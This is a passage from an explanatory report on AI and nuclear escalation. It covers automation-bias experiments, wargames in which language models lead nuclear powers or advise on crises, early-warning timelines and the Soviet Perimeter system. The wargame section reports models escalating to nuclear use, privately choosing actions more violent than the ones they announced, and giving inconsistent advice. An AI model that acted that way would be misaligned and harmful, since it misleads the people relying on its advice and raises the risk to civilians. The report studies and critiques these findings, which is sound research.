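Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. The later finding that cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public weakens that argument. Surveys of the public may therefore exaggerate automation bias in armed forces.

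Cadets are also an imperfect substitute for a wartime staff. They were about 22 years old and took a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 conjoint experiment by Paul Lushenko with members of the US military. It asked them to judge hypothetical cases, so it is better evidence of attitudes towards AI than of errors in using it. The pilots in Mosier's study had professional experience and still made both kinds of error.

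The tasks differ from war in other ways. Participants could check a gauge and know within a second whether a warning was true, while a military staff may never learn what was inside a building. The advice was a button to press, a missile to choose or a label for an aircraft, whereas a language model can produce a fluent page of reasoning. Errors were also frequent, affecting 12 of Skitka's 100 events and about half of the advice about aircraft. If a real system is wrong once in 200 recommendations, staff will have much less practice at catching errors. Months of fatigue could also make them less careful, while training and the knowledge that lives are at stake could make them more careful, so it is unclear whether the laboratory figures are too high or too low.

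Some over-reliance would not appear in an experiment on individuals. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation's standard procedures can require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. An officer who obeys such a rule may have no bias to correct, and only the commander who wrote it can fix the problem.

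## Simulated crises with human players and language models

In a wargame, players make decisions in an invented conflict and researchers record them. The experiments on automation bias tested one person's response to a recommendation, but a crisis has at least two sides, and each reacts to the other. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so researchers rely heavily on games to study how one might begin. People played the earlier games about AI and escalation. In many recent ones, language models play the leaders or advise them, which makes it easier to run thousands of trials but harder to interpret the results.

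### Games with human players

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance it. All four had AI and autonomous weapons. In the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong recalls that the team had wondered whether machines might destroy only each other, without anyone caring very much. Instead the fighting killed people, and "it was a different game after that". The machines escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage.

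RAND attributes this inadvertent escalation to the speed of the autonomous systems. Players also switched their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, so governments may have a reason other than saving time to take people out of the loop. For example, a government that sets its ships to fire automatically makes its threat more believable, because it may no longer be able to hold back. The signal works only if the other side notices and understands it, and RAND expects machines to be worse than people at reading such signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

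A single scenario in which the machines exist only in the game's rules can show how unwanted escalation might happen, but not how likely it is. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* criticises earlier warnings about AI and escalation on these grounds, and reports on games that CSIS designed as an experiment in 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They led Green, a nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. One received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it.

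Purple's moves followed a script that became more violent each round:

- **Round 1** was a crisis without fighting. Each player chose three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options.
- **Round 2** began with missile strikes on the ally's airfield and naval base, which also killed four Green advisers. Players chose a military response and which part of Purple's command network to attack.
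- **Round 3** began with conventional strikes across the region, including on Green's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites. Purple also threatened to use nuclear weapons.

The two groups did not differ significantly in their overall strategy, choice of targets or estimates of the nuclear risk. The significant difference came in the third round, when players who didn't know how Purple used AI chose a stronger conventional response, hoping to end the fighting sooner.

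That result is plausible but weakly supported. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. If the intelligence estimate made no difference, six independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one statistically significant result. With only 29 players, the experiment could also have missed real differences, so it does not support CSIS's statement that AI "does not pose risks on its own".

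CSIS varied what players knew about a rival's AI but did not speed up any decisions, so its results do not contradict RAND's warning about speed. In the discussions, some players wanted to attack Purple's decision-making systems to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. Others worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its software giving advice based on old data.

### Language models as national leaders

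Two studies from 2024 started the debate about how language models behave in a crisis. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models run invented countries. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with more than 100 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

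In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) let models play against each other for longer. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides moved at once, and the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory. A large enough lead in territory won the game immediately.

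Payne also included accidents. When a model chose an action at or above the level of a nuclear warning, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of moving that action one to three steps up the scale. Only the side that had the accident learned that the escalation was accidental.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond a nuclear warning. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because of accidents. In one of the accidental cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident turned them into an attack on cities.

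Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks. Public announcements were also a poor guide to actions in the most dangerous moments. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at the highest levels 60 percent of its actions went further than it had announced.

The scale included eight options for making concessions or pulling back. No model ever chose one, even when it was losing, and Payne concludes that none chose accommodation or withdrawal. That conclusion depends partly on how the options are labelled. Models chose "Return to Start Line" 45 times, in about 7 percent of their actions, and this option sends all forces back to their positions before the crisis. Most people would call that a withdrawal, but Payne classes it as the status quo. The models therefore sometimes undid a move, but they never gave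 up anything they had held at the start.

### A limit on turns is not a limit on thinking

Nine of Payne's games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were very different:

| Model | Wins in open-ended games | Wins in games with a deadline |
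|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

In open-ended games GPT-5.2 was usually restrained, and its opponents took advantage of this. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game.

The models went through the same steps of assessment, prediction and choice in every turn, however few turns remained. The deadline took away their chances to recover later but not their time to think, so this result is not evidence that hurried decisions are more aggressive. A leader can face this kind of deadline even with a week to consider a decision, for example because a treaty expires on Friday. Having only six minutes to judge a warning is a different problem. To study it, an experimenter would have to keep the scenario the same and vary the minutes a person has, or the amount of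 reasoning a model may do.

The deadline games also had different scenarios. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that failing to strike meant certain destruction. In Schelling's model, this puts the advantage of striking first close to its maximum, so even a small risk of an enemy attack is a reason to attack. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the scenario. The sample is also so small that one more win or loss would change Claude's win rate by 17 percentage points.

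The scoring made last-minute escalation especially attractive. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude needed a 5-point lead to win outright and led by 3.98 after ten or eleven turns. GPT-5.2 then threatened nuclear attacks on major cities and won the game. In a real crisis, a threat would not by itself transfer territory that the other side's army occupied.

### The same question five times

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark uses single questions instead of long games. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues varied which country the model was advising and, in some versions, added sentences that raised the pressure. They put each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to eight models five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

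In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Less than 2 percent of each model's answers recommended using nuclear weapons, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

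Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation arose because Jensen and colleagues used a setting that makes answers somewhat random and shuffled the order of the options each time. But a good adviser would not switch between a nuclear threat and something milder for either reason.

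Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one out of five answers to a particular question. A leader who asks once has a 20 percent chance of getting that recommendation, and cannot tell from that one answer that the next would probably be different. Asking five times gives a 67 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Repeating a question may take only seconds, so staff could check for inconsistent answers even in a crisis.

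Consistent answers can still be bad. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers, matching on 72 percent of the escalation prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model. Five matching answers from one model do not independently confirm each other, just as matching results from five programs that read the same image do not.

The country being advised affected the models' answers more than added pressure did. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Adding pressure, with sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, raised the rate significantly for three of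 the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. A frightened staff officer who adds such a sentence to a prompt could therefore change the advice without adding any facts about the enemy's actions.

Jensen and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so the benchmark cannot show whether human experts would be more cautious or more consistent.

### Reasoning in Japanese

The language a model reasons in can matter even more than the wording of the question. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move of a simulated contest over a resource. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, and a launch guaranteed victory. The prompt said that the country's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the task as a game because several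 models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes.

In one version, the model's side was already far ahead and had no need to launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended a launch in 40 percent of runs in English, but in none of the 30 runs in Japanese. To find out whether the language of the prompt or of the reasoning was responsible, Touchent varied them separately and told the model which language to use for its analysis.

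| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language of the reasoning had the larger effect. In Japanese, the model often raised civilian deaths or moral objections to a launch, although the prompt had mentioned neither. It did so less often in English, but there too it was more likely to hold back when it did. In the first English test, the model held back in 12 of the 13 runs where it used moral terms, and launched in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. The model produces its reasoning and its decision together, so this does not prove that the moral terms caused the restraint.

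Instructing the model to write out an analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 percent. This is only one model in one scenario, but it suggests that more reasoning does not always lead to more caution. If a model reasons only about how to win, more analysis may strengthen the case for attacking.

Switching to another language is not a reliable safeguard. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 13 percent of runs in Japanese and 53 percent in English, but in every run in French. Two allied headquarters that asked the same model the same question in English and French could therefore get opposite advice. Touchent used a Claude model to translate the prompts, which may have changed their tone, but the test with an English prompt and Japanese reasoning avoids that problem.

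### Does the model escalate, or does the game?

Nuclear use appeared in under 2 percent of the benchmark's answers and in 95 percent of Payne's games, which averaged 31 decisions each. Counting by game rather than by answer explains part of the gap. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of leading to nuclear use, 47 percent of 31-decision games would include it.

Differences between the tests probably account for much of the rest. All three research teams tested GPT-5.2, with very different results:

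| Study | Task | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a written crisis, with no score | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Gain territory over many turns | 64% of games |
| Touchent | Win on the last move, with no possible retaliation | 93–100% of runs |

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons more often in tests that rewarded winning more and counted the harm from nuclear war less. The tests also differed in other ways, so this pattern is only suggestive.

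League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describe a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* The AI players set their own goals and could make any move they liked. They avoided war, even after the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and present their finding as a hypothesis.

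Panda and Reddie (2026) offer a different explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Models learn from published writing about nuclear strategy, most of which is about threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them. Officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data.

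Both explanations could be true, since a model could learn how to escalate in training and then do so because it serves the game's objective. League and Dawson propose to separate them by running a single model through one scenario a few hundred times, changing only whether it has a set goal and whether it picks its actions from a menu. Until someone does this, the conclusion that language models are warlike is too broad.

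There is also evidence that people can be more aggressive than the software. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compares a human team with an AI system, both playing the US National Security Council in a crisis over Taiwan. The people consistently raised the stakes and signalled they were willing to confront China directly, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. This was one exercise, but its result is the opposite of what Lamparth and colleagues found.

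### Advice for a leader in a hurry

Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models are evidence of how models behave, not of how human leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis. They are right, which limits what we can conclude from headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI. No state is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The results are more relevant to advice, since a model could summarise the intelligence or draft the options that a leader sees.

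The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* likewise suggests that changes in information flow, confidence in predictions and the time available may matter more than full autonomy. AI could also influence decisions long before a crisis. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) opposes reducing the human role in launch decisions but wants the US military to use language models to study how conflicts escalate. If planners treat a model's tendency to choose threats as evidence of how wars develop, that tendency could shape the plans that a leader later has minutes to choose from.

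The list of options can steer a model's advice. The benchmark did not let models ask for more information, consult allies or negotiate privately. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Most of the alternatives that models proposed across the benchmark combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

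However, a leader in a hurry might not finish reading a longer list. In the Taiwan exercise, the AI system tried to cover nearly every angle, while the human team concentrated on what it considered most urgent. An aide could shorten the AI system's list, but then the aide's judgment about what to leave out would matter as much as the model's.

None of these studies measured how often a leader would follow a model's advice. The flight-simulator experiments suggest that people often accept a wrong recommendation without checking it, but the participants were students whose decisions could not start a war. Fear of the consequences might make a leader more sceptical, or more anxious to defer to a model that sounds certain. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI opponent in an Arctic crisis, but it was designed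 to test how convincingly the AI could play a hostile state. A more direct test would give experienced officials the same crisis, vary the advice and the time available, and record when they changed their minds.

Even that experiment could not reproduce the fear of killing millions of people. League and Dawson add that games encourage players to act, since doing nothing is dull, whereas real leaders often wait. Developers have also replaced the models in these studies with newer ones, which may behave differently. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system with the instructions, documents and tools it will have in actual use. A defence ministry would have to repeat those tests whenever its supplier changed the model.

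## Nuclear warning, decision time and AI

The players in these games could spend a whole turn on a decision. A US president who learned of a real missile attack would have about seven minutes to decide by one published estimate, and two or three by another. Much of the remaining time before the missiles landed would go to operating nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of an attack, connect leaders with their advisers and transmit nuclear orders.

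### From launch to decision

A missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), a timeline by a former missile launch officer, shows what would happen in that time.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the missile's engine |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
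| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff alert the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president chooses and proves his identity, and the Pentagon sends the launch order |
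| 20–22 | Crews check the order and prepare their missiles |
| 22–27 | US missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode in the United States |

The president's deadline is calculated by counting back from minute 27, when the first warheads could explode. The US missiles need five minutes to leave their silos, the crews need two to check the order, and the Pentagon needs about three to receive and send it, so the president has until minute 17 to choose. A 1975 RAND report, which the National Security Archive (2019) describes, likewise estimated that US land-based missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision.

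Launch under attack means firing missiles after the enemy's have taken off but before they arrive. The United States adopted this posture in 1979, according to an article in War on the Rocks, because planners feared that a Soviet first strike would leave the country unable to retaliate. An archived version of *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* quotes Michael Hayden, a retired general and former CIA director, as saying that the system "is not designed to debate the decision".

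Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives the president "at best 2-3 minutes" to weigh the options, less than half of Blair's seven. The two estimates may be closer than they look, because in Blair's timeline the radars may not confirm the attack until minute 15, and a president who waited for them would have two minutes left. Advisers may not be much help in those minutes. Blair notes that senior officials sometimes fail to join the conference in time, in both exercises and real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. The president can order a launch without anyone's consent, and the missiles can't be recalled afterward.

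The deadline applies only to silo missiles. US submarines would start firing around minute 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads had landed, and bombers would attack 8 to 12 hours later. A president who waited might lose most of the silo missiles but could still retaliate. The shortage of time is therefore partly a choice, and a country with submarines at sea can already use Schelling's remedy of making it safe to wait.

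### Two standards of warning

Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a partly censored STRATCOM document on missile warning. The document dates from 2011, so newer procedures may have replaced it. It divides missile warning into detection (picking out a launch from noise such as solar glare or the northern lights), discrimination (working out whether the missile threatens the United States or its allies) and notification. According to the document, staff can adjust how often the system produces false reports but can never eliminate them.

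For an attack on North America, the military wants both a satellite and a radar to detect the missiles. The satellite detects heat and the radar detects radio echoes, so sunlight that causes a false alarm on the satellite should not also cause one on the radar.

Warning for troops in a theatre follows a different standard. Short-range missiles arrive so quickly that commanders prefer a fast report to a certain one and accept more false reports. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to release a theatre warning, which prevents accidental reports. In a crisis or war, the site commander can reduce this to one. This saves seconds but removes a safeguard when a false report could do the most harm.

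### How far AI has entered NC3

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that US warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, while people interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. A Pentagon plan reported in September 2026 was for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Other proposals would compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor.

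According to *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026), AI is also helping to protect NC3 against cyberattack. In war games described in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), many players who discovered a cyber weakness in an opponent's NC3 exploited it, and in one scenario 11 to 21 percent of the groups with such an advantage launched a nuclear attack.

According to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*, the Air Force also wants to use AI in missile maintenance, which is further from the launch decision. Maintenance records for its ageing Minuteman III missiles are scattered across some 60 systems, and it wants an AI interface for them.

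Analysts disagree about how far all this had gone by late 2026. Scharre and Depp wrote in June that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. Three months later, Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) described the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as "racing" to add AI to conventional and nuclear command systems. The disagreement is partly about which uses count as nuclear. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear risks, includes intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support among the uses that already affect nuclear forces. A model that summarises reports on Russian troop movements may not be part of NC3, but its summary could affect what the president hears at minute 9.

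None of these accounts names an AI system that judges whether an attack is real or recommends a launch, but STRATCOM's commanders want more AI. General Anthony Cotton said in 2024 that it would provide "decision advantage", but also called for a human decision in the loop (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*, 2025). His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said that the first nation to use AI responsibly for sensing, planning and command would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage" (GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*).

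Software that assesses an enemy's intentions has a discouraging precedent in VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike during the Cold War. Schwartz and Horowitz explain that Soviet officials mainly gave it data that fitted their existing fears. Its biased results contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

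### What an alarm is worth

Like the launcher detector in the earlier example, an accurate warning sensor can produce mostly false alarms because what it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 checks takes place during a real attack, and that the sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the other checks. In a million checks, it would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 9 percent of its alarms would therefore be real.

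The table repeats the calculation for other rates of attack, and for a second, independent sensor with the same accuracy.

| Checks that coincide with a real attack (illustrative) | Chance that one sensor's alarm is real | Chance if both sensors agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% |

The right-hand column shows why the military wants a radar to confirm what a satellite detects. The differences between the rows are more troubling, because nobody knows the true rate. No such attack has ever happened, so officers have to rely on their own sense of how likely one is. In a quiet year, they might assume the rate in the top row and dismiss an alarm. After a week of fighting between nuclear powers, they might find the bottom row more realistic and take the same alarm as near-certain proof of an attack.

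AI could improve these odds. If software cut false alarms tenfold without missing more attacks, an alarm in the middle row would be real 50 percent of the time instead of 9. Developers can use many test flights and space launches to train such software to recognize missiles, but they have no data on nuclear attacks. Agahi points out that judging whether a launch is a real threat also takes political and military context that the software may lack. Software can calculate where a missile will land, but the trajectory does not show whether someone fired it by mistake.

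### Which time AI shortens

Staff also need time to find out whether an alarm is real. In a second illustration, this takes three minutes on average, but sometimes much longer. The times follow an exponential distribution, so an alarm still open after five minutes will take another three minutes on average, the same as a new one. The share of alarms still unresolved after *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average time in minutes.

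| Average time to resolve an alarm (illustrative) | Time available | Alarms still unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 min | 10 min | 4% |
| 3 min | 5 min | 19% |
| 1.5 min | 5 min | 4% |
| 1.5 min | 2.5 min | 19% |

Cutting the time available from ten minutes to five makes a leader more than five times as likely to have to decide without knowing whether the alarm is real. Halving the time it takes to check an alarm cancels out that increase. AI can therefore reduce the danger or add to it, depending on which time it shortens. Software that verifies launches faster moves a country from the second row to the third. If AI then helps a rival to strike with less warning, or if planners respond to faster checks by setting an earlier deadline, the country ends up in the fourth row, where it is no safer than in the second.

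A leader can refuse to act on an unresolved alarm, but that is when a mistaken launch is most likely, so supporters of AI in early warning have a strong argument. Faster and more accurate warning would leave a leader more of the half-hour to think, and software can examine far more data in a few minutes than people can.

One weakness in this argument is that the alarms AI resolves fastest may not be the dangerous ones. Suppose that 90 out of 100 alarms take one minute to resolve and the other ten take 21 minutes, again an average of three. If AI cuts the easy cases to six seconds, the average falls to 2.2 minutes, but ten alarms are still unresolved after five minutes. The relevant measure is therefore the number of alarms still open at the deadline, which may not fall when the average does.

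Combining the data could also remove the safeguard of having independent satellite and radar warnings. If one model takes in both feeds and reports "94 percent confidence", a fault in the model affects everything the president hears. Staff could still check the feeds separately, as officers did during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, but only if their display shows both feeds and they are still in the habit of checking. NTI doubts that human control means much when people depend on AI-generated assessments or must decide so fast that they need AI to keep up.

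Finding faulty equipment is a more promising use of AI. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from test data and a broken chip, and a program could flag within seconds that a screen was showing missiles no sensor had detected. That would take only a simple comparison, without machine learning. AI might add more by recognising a sensor that is failing gradually. Staff can also act on such a warning by inspecting the sensor, without having to trust a model's assessment of an attack.

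### From a conventional war to a nuclear alarm

A conventional war can interfere with nuclear warning even if neither side intends it. One reason is entanglement, the use of the same sensors, satellites or networks for both conventional and nuclear missions. The infrared satellites that warn American troops of short-range missiles also warn Washington of a nuclear attack, and in 2011 both kinds of warning passed through the same control station in Colorado, as Hayes shows.

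An enemy might disable one of these satellites just to protect its short-range missiles. American officers would see that part of their nuclear warning system had failed, but not why. They might well conclude that a nuclear attack had become more likely, and they would have one fewer sensor to check with. In the first illustration, that conclusion moves them down a row.

War also produces many more launches to assess. The operators in Colorado see perhaps 6 to 20 missiles on a quiet shift, while the recent wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have involved hundreds in a day. Hayes argues that loosely connected regional commands once contained local mistakes, and worries that a centralised system could now spread them within minutes. That is Hayes's reading of one old document, but it suggests a drawback to the "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities" that Cotton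 saw as a benefit of AI.

Targeting software can create a similar risk. Several countries have missiles that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. A detector that correctly identifies a missile launcher may not be able to tell which kind of warhead it carries, and an army that destroys launchers as fast as it finds them could destroy part of its enemy's nuclear force. Arms Control Today warns that AI-planned attacks on nuclear-related sites could provoke nuclear retaliation. It adds that India made such an attack on Pakistan in 2025, but gives no source.

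A country may also fear for its nuclear forces before anyone attacks them. Mobile missiles deter a first strike because an enemy cannot find them all. Schwartz and Horowitz mention earlier work on how AI could make a disarming strike possible by helping to track submarines and other nuclear delivery systems. Such a strike would still be very hard. If software had a 90 percent chance of locating each of 100 launchers, independently of the others, it would miss ten on average, and the chance of locating all 100 at once would be about 1 in 38,000. A launcher moving at 60 km/h could also travel 30 km during a half-hour missile flight, so the attacker would have to keep tracking it until the warhead arrived.

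The country that owns the launchers can take little comfort from this calculation, because it doesn't know how well its rival can see them. It also can't assume that each launcher's chance of escape is independent of the others', since one flaw in their camouflage could reveal them all. If it prepares for the worst, it may send its missiles out earlier in a crisis, let local officers fire them, or plan to launch on warning of an attack. Each of these steps protects the missiles but leaves less time or fewer people to catch a false alarm. A tracking system can therefore make a crisis more dangerous even if it doesn't work well enough for a first strike.

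A live map could expose a leader to the same problem. Suppose a president follows a regional war on a screen that shows theatre warnings and nuclear warnings together. The theatre reports have met a lower standard of proof, but they may look equally reliable on the map. Software might count a theatre report as confirmation of a nuclear one, although both came from the same satellite. Separate symbols, with the original sensor named beside each, would make this mistake less likely. But the president would still see some reports before specialists had finished checking them.

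### Perimeter

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had switched the system on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one, it checked whether it still had a working link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

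Descriptions of Perimeter differ on how automatic it was. Popular accounts often describe it as a doomsday machine that could fire by itself. Schwartz and Horowitz treat it as an automated launch system in their abstract but call it "semiautonomous" in their introduction. In the sequence they describe, the system automatically determined who had the authority to launch, but a person decided whether to use it.

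The official in the bunker would have been in the loop, with full authority to refuse, but would have had trouble getting information. An accidental explosion combined with a broken cable could have looked much the same as an attack that had destroyed Moscow, and the official would have been unable to reach the people who could explain the difference.

Perimeter could also have made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who trusts that retaliation will follow in any case has less reason to act on an uncertain warning. The American strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an AI-based US equivalent in 2019, arguing that hypersonic and stealthy weapons leave too little time to respond. Even writers who favour AI elsewhere in NC3, such as Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, insist that accountable people must decide on any use of nuclear weapons. The United States needs such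 a system less than the proposal implies, since its submarines can already retaliate after an attack.

### Would an automated threat be more believable?

A country could also automate its nuclear weapons to intimidate others. A threat of nuclear war against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Schelling observed that a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can win, because only the other driver can still avoid a crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer might work the same way.

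Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants first read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Putin did not mention nuclear weapons. Participants then read a version with an explicit nuclear threat. In some cases the threat was automated, so that Russian AI would launch a nuclear weapon if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile or strike aircraft.

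In an experiment with 800 members of the public, people estimated the chance of Russian nuclear use to be 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when it was an explicit threat that Putin would carry out himself. The share who strongly opposed defying the threat rose from 11 to 20 percent. The text said a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, which may have exaggerated the contrast. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out this wording. People still found the automated threat more believable, but it no longer made them significantly less willing to defy Russia.

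The third experiment used the milder wording with 117 members of Parliament, who each read both kinds of explicit threat.

| Average response from MPs | No explicit nuclear threat | Explicit threat, not automated | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons if NATO defies it | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying the threat (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
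| Chance of accidental nuclear use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation did not significantly change the MPs' estimates of how likely a nuclear attack or accident was. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the threat when it was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought automation would give them a better excuse for backing down.

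Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) later summarised the results for a general audience in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, writing that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. Only the first experiment showed both effects. The second gave clear evidence only of greater credibility, and the third only of greater willingness to back down. Since MPs have more influence on such decisions than the public does, the experiments give a government some reason to consider automating its threats, but not a strong one.

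The threat also has drawbacks for the country that makes it. Explicit threats made the public see Russia as more dangerous and increased support for military spending, compared with the version that did not mention nuclear weapons. An automated system would also act on every false alarm. If it relied on the sensor from the first illustration, it would launch by mistake about ten times for every real attack it answered.

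Participants in the experiments read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was switched on. In a real crisis, NATO might have only Putin's word for it. If NATO did not believe him, Russia would risk an accidental launch without gaining any leverage.

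## Rules on human control and whether they can be checked

NATO could not easily find out whether Putin had really handed a launch decision to a computer. Many governments have promised that a person will always decide, which is just as hard to check. Their official documents often commit them to less than their officials suggest.

A hypothetical case helps to compare these documents. A leader receives an AI summary of 40 intelligence reports that nobody has checked against the originals. The summary identifies a building as an enemy headquarters, and two minutes later the leader approves a guided missile strike on it. A person makes the decision but has almost no chance of catching a mistake.

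### Directive 3000.09

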